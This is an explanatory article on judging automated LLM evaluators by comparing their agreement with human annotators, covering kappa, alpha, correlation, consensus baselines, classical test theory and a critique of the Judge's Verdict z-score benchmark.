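# Judging automated evaluators against human agreement: baselines and z-scores

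## Annotators, automated judges and how agreement is measured

An automated judge is a program, now usually a large language model (LLM), that labels or scores items, most often answers written by another AI system. Annotators are people who do the same job. Before relying on a judge, researchers commonly test it on items that annotators have also labelled, and check whether it agrees with the annotators as well as they agree with each other. Some studies convert the result to a z-score, which is the judge's agreement minus the average human agreement, divided by the standard deviation of the human agreement scores.

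To measure how often a model breaks a safety rule, a developer typically runs it on a large set of prompts, has the judge flag the responses that break the rule, and uses the share flagged as the model's score. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, point out that these scores inform release decisions, so a judge's errors affect those decisions too. The stakes can be concrete, as in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), where LLM judges rate chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis on seven criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion.

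LLM judges are known to make systematic errors. They tend to favour longer answers, answers that come later in a list, and text that the same model wrote (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*). Running a judge twice does not expose these errors. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs (a test–retest reliability of 0.992). Yet when it saw each pair in both orders, the rate at which it chose the answer in a given position was 19 percentage points away from the even split expected of an unbiased judge. Judges therefore need to be checked against an outside reference, which in practice means human judgments.

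### Why human agreement is the reference

Collot and colleagues argue that when true labels exist, one should measure accuracy against them rather than agreement between raters. But there are no true labels for whether a summary is coherent or a reply is stigmatising, only human labels, which differ from person to person. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement metrics in language research, attributes these differences to ambiguous texts, vague guidelines and differing preferences, and warns against treating all disagreement as noise.

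Even a good annotator does not match the others perfectly, so a judge's rate of agreement with people means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. Agreement of 80% would be excellent on a task where two people agree on 78% of items, but poor on one where they agree on 97%.

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the automated judge agreed with six annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons. The judge was therefore about 2 points below the human agreement rate, a difference of two responses in 90 comparisons, although it was 13 points below perfect agreement.

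Human annotators sometimes agree much more closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. With agreement this high, annotator noise can hardly explain a large gap between the judge and the humans.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which people gave the ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. One crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not scoring at random. Narayanan claims only that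 researchers reporting an agreement figure have to name the panel they used, not that either panel was right.

### From raw agreement to Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that get the same label from both raters. Its weakness is that two raters will agree on some items by luck. The teaching notes *Measurement in Health and Disease* illustrate this with invented data for two observers who each sort 100 cases into "yes" and "no". Read A as an annotator, B as a judge, and "yes" as "this answer breaks the rule":

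| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: no | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 cases, so the observed agreement Po is 0.80. Now suppose both had labelled at random, each keeping the same overall frequencies of 20% "yes" and 80% "no". Both would have said "yes" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and both "no" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is therefore 0.68. Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, combined the two figures into what is now Cohen's kappa:

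kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The two raters' agreement was 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

The same notes add an observer C who answers "no" to everything. C also agrees with A on 80 of the 100 cases. But Pe is now 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, so kappa is exactly 0, as it should be for a judge that never finds a violation. Raw agreement of 80% can also occur with a respectable kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

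The correction for chance is often large with real judges. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with one answer marked as better, Norman and colleagues found that their judges' raw agreement ranged from 0.83 to 0.96 and their kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

### Ordered scores and more than two raters

Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad, even though on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses. The penalty grows with the distance between the two scores under linear weights, and with the square of that distance under quadratic weights. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an example in which a general practitioner and a health visitor each rated the health of 366 patients from "poor" to "excellent". The same ratings give a kappa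 of 0.13 unweighted, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights, so a kappa for ordered scores is hard to interpret unless the study states its weights.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a panel of annotators. It averages, over all items, the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label, then corrects for chance using the label frequencies of the whole panel. Each item needs the same number of labels. In another example from the notes, ten therapists sorted 40 recorded statements into three types, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43.

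Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, tolerates missing labels, and lets the researcher define how far apart two labels are. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistent LLM judges are with themselves, relies mainly on alpha and fits the distance function to the type of rating in each benchmark. Alpha pools two raters' label frequencies, while Cohen's kappa keeps them separate, so alpha is closely related to an older coefficient, Scott's pi. James is therefore slightly wrong to write that alpha equals Cohen's kappa for two raters, unordered labels and no missing labels. Alpha and kappa are usually close unless one rater uses a label much more often than the other.

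### Correlation misses a harsh judge

Many studies report a correlation between judge and human scores instead of an agreement coefficient, but correlation can be high even when the scores don't match. If an annotator scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a judge gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1.0 although the two never give the same score. Unweighted kappa is −0.19. With a pass mark of 3, the annotator passes three answers and the judge passes two, so the judge's pass rate is too low.

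In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) make the same point with an illustrative judge that scores 0.3 points below people on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores can be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. Li and colleagues found the same problem in real ratings of SummEval items, where the average LLM score correlated fairly well with the average human score. They also calculated a version of the intraclass correlation, a coefficient for numerical scores, that counts constant offsets as disagreement. It was only 0.58 on their best-performing scale.

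Weighted kappa is a partial remedy at best. With quadratic weights, the harsh judge in the five-answer example gets 0.80, because all its errors are small. That leniency, or even plain correlation, may be fine if only the ranking of answers matters, but not if the scores are compared with a threshold or used to compute a pass rate.

### Kappa falls when one label dominates

Kappa has its own trap. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show it with two examiners who inspected the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They then rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, leaving the number of disagreements alone:

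| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 52 | 1 | 7 | 88% | 86% | 0.18 |
| Rebalanced data | 27 | 26 | 7 | 88% | 50% | 0.77 |

When nearly every label is "yes", chance alone produces 86% agreement, which leaves little room for observers to exceed it. *Measurement in Health and Disease* derives the general pattern for two observers who are each correct with the same probability on every case. If both are right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of cases, whatever the share of cases that are truly "yes". But the formula in the notes gives a kappa of 0.64 when that share is half and 0.25 when it is only 5%.

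This matters for AI safety work because violations are usually rare. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its label sets are skewed by design. It reports raw agreement along with Gwet's AC1, whose chance term is steadier under skew, and PABAK, which equals 2 × Po − 1 for two labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) keeps kappa and alpha but reports raw agreement beside them.

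Without kappa, though, poor agreement on a rare label can go unnoticed. PABAK for the real dog data is a high 0.77, but the two examiners agreed on only one of the eight eyes that at least one of them had marked "no". If "no" is the rare, dangerous answer, a kappa of 0.18 is a fair warning. Kowalska and colleagues recommend keeping kappa and reporting the label balance next to it, which seems better.

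A human baseline from the same items removes much of the difficulty. If skewed labels lower the judge's kappa, they also lower the annotators' kappas with each other, so comparing them is more reliable than using either number alone. The comparison is still imperfect, because a judge that uses the rare label more or less often than people do also changes the chance agreement used to calculate its kappa.

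### Why verbal labels are no substitute

Many papers interpret kappa using a scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977) instead of a baseline. On this scale, a kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the records of patients in Winnipeg and New Orleans.

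The bands don't account for label balance, so the two rows of dog data are labelled "slight" and "substantial" despite having identical raw agreement. They also don't account for how hard the task is for people. In *NormasTCU* (2026), four humans and three LLMs, each LLM under two prompts, rated how relevant documents were to search queries in Brazilian Portuguese. Most human–LLM pairs reached a weighted kappa between 0.41 and 0.60, which is "moderate". But the human pairs ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, and many human–LLM pairs agreed less than any human pair did. On a task where people reach only 0.45 with each other, the same "moderate" judge would agree with people about as well as they agree with each other.

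### Means, standard deviations and z-scores

If people average 0.70 and a judge gets 0.60, whether that 0.10 gap is big depends on how much the human figures vary. The usual measure of that variation is the standard deviation.

Suppose four students score 53, 59, 61 and 67 on a test. The mean is their sum divided by four, which is 60. The distances from the mean are −7, −1, 1 and 7; their squares are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, and the square root of 25 gives a standard deviation of 5. A z-score states how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean:

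z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

A fifth student who scores 70 has a z-score of (70 − 60)/5 = +2, and one who scores 55 has −1. When the values are a sample, many textbooks divide the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of values. That would make the standard deviation here 5.8 and the first z-score 1.7. The change is noticeable only because there are so few students.

Research on raters uses z-scores in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first standardises each rater's raw scores by that rater's own mean and standard deviation, so that harsh and lenient raters can be compared. The second standardises agreement. It measures how many standard deviations a judge's average kappa with the annotators lies from the mean of the kappas that annotators reach with each other. Han and colleagues use the second kind to rank judges. If human kappas average 0.70 with a standard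 deviation of 0.05, a judge at 0.60 has a z-score of −2 and looks like an outlier. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the same judge has a z-score of −1 and looks fairly ordinary, although neither its labels nor the average human agreement has changed.

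## How a human baseline is measured

Suppose five annotators and a judge have all scored the same 200 answers. Researchers commonly turn the annotators' scores into a baseline in one of three ways, and each requires calculating a different statistic for the judge.

| Design | Human figure | Figure for the judge | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Average agreement over every pair of annotators (ten pairs for five people) | Average of the judge's agreement with each annotator separately | At least two, and three to see any spread |
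| Leave-one-out | Each annotator's agreement with the consensus label of the other four, averaged over the five | The judge's agreement with those same four-person consensus labels, averaged | At least three, preferably more |
| Full consensus | Each annotator's agreement with the consensus label of all five | The judge's agreement with the same label, though each annotator has an advantage from having contributed to it | At least three, preferably many |

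*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the all-pairs and leave-one-out designs to test LLM judges of software text, such as code summaries. The paper recommends at least four annotators for leave-one-out. With three, the consensus comes from only two people, and in the paper's three-person data, that consensus was usually not much easier to agree with than a single person.

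All three designs work best when the same annotators label every item. Otherwise an annotator who happened to get the hard items will look unreliable. In one dataset that He and colleagues use, three of nine annotators scored each summary, and the published file doesn't record which three. One can still calculate average agreement from such data, but not how much individual annotators differ.

The labels also have to be independent. Annotators who discuss items or see each other's answers will agree more than they would if they worked separately, and annotators who see the judge's answers may give answers closer to the judge's. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the two annotators worked from the same prompt as the LLM and saw neither each other's labels nor the LLM's. Labels revised after discussion can make a good answer key, but they don't measure how often people agree on their own.

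### Why an average is easier to agree with

Many studies compare the judge with the annotators' consensus but compare individual annotators with each other. This gives the judge an advantage, because any rater, human or machine, will tend to correlate better with the average of several people's scores than with one person's. Averaging partly cancels out individual mistakes and quirks.

Classical test theory, the standard statistical model of test scores, gives the size of the effect. It treats each score as a true score plus a random error. The "true" score here is only the average that an endless supply of similar annotators would give, so it need not be correct in any deeper sense. Let V be the variance of the true scores across items (variance is the square of the standard deviation), E the variance of one annotator's errors, and n the number of annotators in the consensus. Averaging n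 independent errors cuts their variance to E/n. So

r1 = V / (V + E)

R = V / (V + E/n) = n × r1 / (1 + (n − 1) × r1)

where r1 is the reliability of a single annotator, which is also the expected correlation between two annotators, and R is the reliability of the consensus. A further annotator from the same population shares only the true score with the consensus, so their correlation is

V / √((V + E) × (V + E/n)) = √(r1 × R)

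If two annotators correlate at r1 and the consensus of a group has reliability R, another annotator should correlate with that consensus at √(r1 × R). Since R is larger than r1, this is higher than r1 unless the annotators are perfectly reliable or agree only by chance. For example, if two annotators correlate at 0.40, a five-person consensus has a reliability of 0.77, and an ordinary sixth annotator would correlate with it at √(0.40 × 0.77) = 0.55. A judge as good as a person would also get 0.55, and comparing that with the 0.40 between two humans would make the judge wrongly appear better than people.

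Whether a judge is better or worse than people, measuring it against the consensus instead of a single annotator multiplies its correlation by √(R/r1), which is 1.39 in this example.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives √(r1 × R) as the expected agreement with the consensus for a program whose errors are as large as one human rater's. A program that predicted the true scores perfectly would get √R, because the consensus still contains some noise. Uto shows that both results hold approximately for quadratic weighted kappa if the program's scores have the same mean and spread as the consensus.

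Uto also checked the maximum by simulation, adding random errors to 1,000 known scores on a scale from 0 to 10. When the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the weighted kappa between the known scores and the average of two simulated raters was 0.89, close to the predicted 0.90. The weighted kappa between the two raters was only 0.68.

The derivation assumes that the annotators' errors are independent of each other and equally large, and that the judge's errors are independent of theirs. If annotators share a bias, averaging won't remove it. If the judge has the same bias, such as a preference for longer answers, its agreement with the consensus will be higher than it would be based on quality alone.

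Majority votes have a similar effect on yes-or-no labels. If annotators are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote of three is right about 97% of the time. A fourth annotator would agree with that vote on 88% of items, but with any one of the three annotators on 82%.

Some consensus rules don't reduce noise in this way. *Tiny Moves* counts an error as present only if both annotators flag it. The consensus usually contains fewer errors than either annotator marked, so a judge that flags errors as often as a person does can look too strict.

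### A check with 80 raters

Most panels are too small to test the formula well. The archive that Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used is an exception. It contains 140 recordings of role-play conversations in English, nearly all by second-language learners, and about 80 trained raters scored each recording on ten criteria. These are the results for fluency:

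| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average correlation between two raters | 0.393 |
| One rater against the consensus, average | 0.621 |
| One rater against the consensus, median | 0.733 |
| Reliability of the 80-rater average (R) | 0.979 |
| Reliability of one rater implied by R (r1) | 0.371 |
| Expected score for matching one person, √(r1 × R) | 0.60 |
| Maximum for a perfect scorer, √R | 0.99 |

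The figures are consistent. An r1 of 0.371 with 80 raters gives an R of 0.979, and √(0.371 × 0.979) is 0.603, close to the measured 0.621. Replacing 0.371 with the observed correlation between raters, 0.393, gives 0.620. Across all ten criteria, the average rater's correlation with the consensus ranged from 0.569 to 0.621.

The trained raters correlate at about 0.39 with each other and about 0.62 with the consensus. Uehara's automated scorer, which combines measurements of speech timing with an LLM's rating, correlates at 0.818 with the consensus. The fair comparison is with 0.60 or 0.62, which it still comfortably exceeds. Comparing it with 0.39 would make it look twice as good as a person.

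Uehara separates the test for matching a person from the theoretical maximum. Dividing 0.818 by 0.99 gives 0.83, an estimate of how well the scorer would correlate with noise-free scores. Uehara warns against using 0.83 as a human target, since the average person is far from reaching it.

The title's word "ceiling" overstates 0.62, which is an average pulled down by some raters who agreed poorly with everyone else. The median rater reached 0.733 and the best 0.88. The scorer beat 81% of the raters. The formula can't show these differences because it assumes that all raters are equally noisy.

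Both benchmarks also depend on the size of the panel. With only three of these raters in the consensus, the formula gives an expected human score of 0.49 and a maximum of 0.80. The same scorer's correlation would fall from 0.818 to about 0.66. Agreement with a consensus is therefore hard to compare between studies with different numbers of annotators. A small panel also makes z-scores less reliable because it gives a poor estimate of the spread between people.

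### How the mismatch changes results

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five LLM judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On one criterion, task quality (whether the answer met checkable requirements), the judges' correlation with individual raters averaged 0.418, while pairs of human raters averaged 0.474. Against the mean of the three raters, the same judges reached 0.519, which would have put them ahead of the humans.

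Classical test theory predicts this increase almost exactly. With three raters who correlate at 0.474, R is 0.73, and multiplying 0.418 by √(0.73/0.474) gives 0.519. An ordinary fourth rater would correlate at about 0.59 with the same average. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out one rater at a time and comparing both that rater and the judges with the mean of the remaining two. The judges score below the human raters on this comparison too.

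He et al. found the same reversal with Krippendorff's alpha. The table shows two of their tasks. In one, nine students and the model Mistral Large rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. In the other, six people and GPT-4 rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their changes, explained the reason for a change. The consensus label is the median score.

| Comparison | Readability: judge | Readability: humans | Commit messages: judge | Commit messages: humans |
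|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with consensus, humans with each other (mismatched) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Judge with consensus, each human with the rest | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Judge with each human, humans in pairs | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On both tasks, the Mistral Large judge leads in the mismatched comparison but trails in both fair ones. On readability, neither fair comparison shows a statistically significant gap, so they don't establish that the judge is better or worse than a student.

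In all nine combinations of task, criterion and programming language that He and colleagues studied, the two fair designs gave gaps within 0.07 of each other. Choosing between them seems to matter less than giving the judge and the humans the same kind of target.

A small mismatch remains in the middle row of the table, because the judge is compared with the median of the whole panel and each human with the median of a panel one person smaller. This mismatch hardly matters with nine annotators but can matter with three. If annotators correlate at 0.40, going from a two-person to a three-person average raises any judge's correlation by about 8%. Scoring the judge against the same reduced panels, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, removes the mismatch.

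The size of the mismatch depends mostly on how well people agree. It almost disappears for the nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. By the formula, one more such person would correlate at 0.98 with their average, compared with 0.967 with a single colleague. Agreement is much lower in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), where pairs of experts correlate at 0.158 on average. The paper compares that figure with an LLM's correlation of 0.715 with the mean of 16 experts. By the formula, a typical expert would correlate at about 0.34 with such a mean, so the LLM is still ahead, but by a much smaller margin.

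### When a constant guess beats a person

Even with a fair target, a comparison can mislead if the measure of agreement rewards cautious ratings. In *SciFigQual-Bench*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had at least three people rate each of 1,200 figures from computer science papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The best automated judge came within one point of the average human rating for 93.4% of figures, but two human raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. Deng and colleagues say that the two percentages measure different things, and they reject the idea that the judge is better than people at checking captions, where two raters came within one point of each other only 52.5% of the time.

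Giving every figure the same score of 8.13, the average for the whole set, came within one point of the human average for 87.9% of figures. Most published figures are decent and score around 8, so a program can do well on this measure without looking at them.

Comparing each rater with the mean of the other raters (leave-one-out) doesn't solve this. On average, a human rater's overall score was 0.70 points from that mean, while the constant guess was 0.565 points from the human mean and the best judge was 0.418. The constant guess therefore has a smaller error than the average rater, even when both are compared with an average, because it never makes a large individual error. But it would have a kappa of zero and could not rank the figures. The best judge's rank correlation of 0.598 with the human averages is better evidence that it can tell good figures from bad ones.

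### JUDGE-BENCH's upper bound

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels. For datasets with several labels per item, they estimate an "upper bound" on how well a model can agree with the combined human label. They draw single human responses to make up an artificial annotator, compare it with the combined label, and average the result over 1,000 draws.

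Bavaresco and colleagues warn that models may exceed these bounds because of errors in estimating them. GPT-4o did so on a set of machine-written recipes, with a correlation of 0.78 against a bound of 0.65. But a model could exceed even a perfectly estimated bound, because the bound describes how well a typical person agrees with the group, and a judge that makes smaller errors than a typical person can do better.

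The idea comes from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) scores a model of brain activity by its average correlation with individual people. No model can score higher than the suitably computed group average, so the group average's score is a true upper limit. JUDGE-BENCH uses the same kind of number as a limit on a model's correlation with the group average itself, but that correlation can exceed it.

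A second flaw pushes the bound up. Each artificial annotator consists of responses that also went into the combined label, so it is partly compared with itself. In the notation used above, a person who belongs to the consensus correlates with it at √(r1/R), not √(r1 × R). With 80 raters the difference is negligible (0.62 against 0.60 in Uehara's data), but with three it can be large. If three people scored independently and at random, each would correlate at about 0.58 with their average, while a fourth person scoring the same way would correlate with it at zero.

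This probably explains some strange entries in JUDGE-BENCH. On NewsRoom, a set of news summaries with three ratings each, the human raters barely agree (an alpha of 0.11), yet the upper bound is 0.62, hardly more than random scores would produce. GPT-4o's 0.59 is close to that bound, but we can learn almost nothing about human skill from it. The simple model doesn't fit these data perfectly, since under it even a perfect judge would score only about 0.52.

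The number of annotators can affect the bound more than how well they agree. For the yes-or-no labels in Topical Chat, a set of dialogues with three annotators, alpha is 0.08 and the bound is a kappa of 0.58. In DICES-990, a set of conversations each labelled for safety by dozens of people, alpha is higher, at 0.14, but the bound is only 0.27.

Nili and colleagues were aware of this inflation and report a range for the best achievable score. The upper estimate keeps each person in the group average, which overestimates that score. The lower estimate leaves each person out, which underestimates it because the average is then based on less data. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends the same two estimates. The lower estimate is the better human baseline for judges, since a judge, like the person left out, didn't contribute to the consensus.

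### Baselines on disputed items

Some researchers split a dataset by how much the annotators disagreed and compute a separate baseline for each part. Automated judges often appear to beat people on the disputed items. For example, He and colleagues examined code summaries to which three annotators gave three different scores for accuracy and completeness. GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the annotators' median score was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the annotators was about zero.

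But the humans were bound to do badly on those items, which were selected because the humans disagreed about them. To see how much this matters, He and colleagues used two annotators to identify disputed summaries and treated a third as the judge. This human judge beat the baseline by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code. GPT-4-turbo, tested against the same pairs of annotators, beat it by only 0.26 on Java and 0.30 on Python.

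With six or more annotators, one group can select the disputed items and another can supply the baseline. When He and colleagues did this for the commit messages, GPT-4's lead on disputed items fell to 0.03, from 0.24 in the mismatched comparison.

### Who the annotators are

A human baseline depends on who the annotators are, and a judge can do well against one group and badly against another, as Narayanan found with experts and crowdworkers on SummEval. Bavaresco and colleagues report that on graded judgments, every model they tested correlated better with non-experts than with experts. They suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as LLMs might, but call this speculative. The expert and non-expert labels come mostly from different datasets, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

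Training doesn't guarantee high agreement. Uehara's trained raters correlated at only 0.39 with each other. Uto analysed ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. Two raters from a pool of 26 trained people scored each essay, and their average weighted kappa was 0.50. Deng and colleagues calibrated their annotators on 50 practice figures and required them to justify each score with specific evidence. They didn't record the annotators' professional credentials, so they avoid calling the ratings expert judgments. A reader can tell from such details which people the judge would be replacing.

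Selecting annotators can change a baseline even more directly. Many projects test annotators on items with known answers and drop those who score poorly. This is a sensible way to remove people who weren't paying attention, but it also tends to raise the average agreement and narrow the spread, because the remaining annotators have all shown that they label similarly.

Suppose six annotators have average kappas with their colleagues of 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.75. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so a judge at 0.60 has a z-score of −0.4 and looks typical of the panel. If a screening test removes the two lowest annotators and the other figures stay the same, the mean rises to 0.725, the standard deviation falls to 0.025, and the judge's z-score falls to −5. In practice, all the remaining kappas, including the judge's, would shift somewhat because they would no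 longer include comparisons with the two removed annotators, but the z-score could still change greatly.

Whether the stricter baseline is better depends on why those two people disagreed with the key. If they were careless, they should be excluded. But on a subjective question, such as whether a reply is stigmatising, they may have held a different view from the researchers who wrote the key. With them excluded, the judge's z-score would measure how far the judge departs from people who share the researchers' view.

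## A benchmark that ranks judges by z-score

In October 2025, Han and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced Judge's Verdict, a benchmark that uses z-scores to sort LLM judges. They tested 54 models, 43 with open weights and 11 closed, and half of them passed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't show which judges are best today. The published numbers are also inconsistent with each other, and this affects which models count as human-like.

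### The answers and the annotators

The judges decided whether an answer was correct, given the question and a reference answer. The 1,994 items come from six datasets: SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia passages), HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), TechQA (technical support questions), EKRAG, DC767 and Coral. The answers come from AI agents and from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers using documents found by a search. The answering model saw the question alone, with retrieved documents, or with the reference documents. When it had documents, it was told to use only those and to say when information was missing.

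Three annotators, whom Han and colleagues call experts, scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. They came from a North American pool at an "internal data factory" and received training and continuous feedback on the quality of their work. This feedback helps produce a consistent answer key, but, like screening annotators, it probably raises the human baseline and narrows the spread.

The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801, according to the paper. That is high, as expected when annotators can check an answer against a reference. A judge that does well here may still do badly on questions with no reference answer, such as whether a reply is stigmatising.

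### How a model scored an answer

The models used Answer Accuracy, a metric from Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating such systems. According to the *Nvidia Metrics* page of the toolkit's documentation, the judge compares the answer with the reference and returns 4 for an exact match, 2 for a partial match or 0 for an inaccurate or irrelevant answer. A second prompt asks for the same rating with the answer and the reference swapped. The software converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. If only one rating is valid, it uses that one.

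A judge that returns 4 and then 2 therefore gets a score of 0.75. The possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while the annotators could choose only 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge also gets two attempts at each item, while each annotator gets one. Averaging the two attempts should give the judge a small advantage when the measure is correlation.

### From correlation to z-score

The benchmark has two steps. First, the judge's scores must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. This is meant to remove judges that can't put the answers in roughly the right order.

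The second step uses Cohen's kappa. Call the annotators A, B and C, and the judge J. There are three pairs of people and three pairs consisting of the judge and a person:

mean human kappa = (kappa AB + kappa AC + kappa BC) / 3

judge kappa = (kappa JA + kappa JB + kappa JC) / 3

z = (judge kappa − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its z-score is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Judges in either group pass, and those below −1 fail.

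The benchmark uses the all-pairs design, so the judge and the people are compared with the same kind of target. The paper's appendix describes super-consistent judges as agreeing unusually well with the "human consensus", but agreement with a consensus would be a different statistic.

The appendix also distinguishes two versions of the comparison. The static version calculates the human mean once, from the three human pairs, so every judge is compared with the same baseline of 0.801. The dynamic version adds the judge to the three annotators to form a group of four, so the human figures change with each judge. Han and colleagues liken this to a Turing test, since a judge passes by blending in with the annotators. The z-scores in their results come from the dynamic version.

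Adding a judge can't change how often A agrees with B on the same items, so the human figures can change only if they include the people's agreement with the judge. One natural way to include it is to average each person's kappas with the other two people and the judge, then take the mean and standard deviation of the three people's averages.

This has a strange effect. Suppose the human pairs have kappas of 0.82 (AB), 0.80 (AC) and 0.78 (BC), and two judges both average 0.73. One agrees equally well with everyone, and the other agrees much better with A than with C:

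| | Kappa with A | Kappa with B | Kappa with C | Static z | Dynamic z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even judge | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −3.5 | −7.0 |
| Uneven judge | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.66 | −3.5 | −1.6 |

For the even judge, the three people's averages are 0.783, 0.777 and 0.770, with a standard deviation of 0.007. For the uneven judge, they are 0.807, 0.777 and 0.747, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The human mean is the same in both cases, but the uneven judge spreads the people's averages further apart, so it gets a much better z-score even though it agrees with people no better on average.

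### Results for the 54 models

Thirty-six models passed the correlation test. Of these, 23 were human-like, 4 were super-consistent and 9 had z-scores below −1. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| Bagel 34B | 0.872 | 0.804 | 1.01 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
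| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.868 | 0.798 | 0.61 | Human-like |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.836 | 0.780 | −0.04 | Human-like |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 | −0.44 | Human-like |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.831 | 0.753 | −0.96 | Human-like |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.823 | 0.754 | −1.31 | Fail |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Fail |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.809 | 0.720 | −1.85 | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.800 | 0.730 | −2.73 | Fail |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.020 | 0.005 | −54.74 | Fail |

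The other two super-consistent judges were Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Five of the 11 closed models passed.

Han and colleagues conclude that training and architecture matter more than size, but their study can't show whether training matters more because it didn't vary training while holding size fixed. Bigger models didn't always do better. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a slightly lower kappa than the 70-billion version. Of two 12-billion-parameter models, Mistral NeMo passed with a z-score of −0.39 and Gemma 3 failed with −2.94. But no model with a stated size below 12 billion parameters passed.

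The cutoff of 1 is a convention. The complete results make it possible to count how the 36 judges that passed the correlation test would fare with other cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Human-like | Super-consistent | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 1.0 (used in the study) | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 0 | 7 |
| 2.0 | 33 | 0 | 3 |

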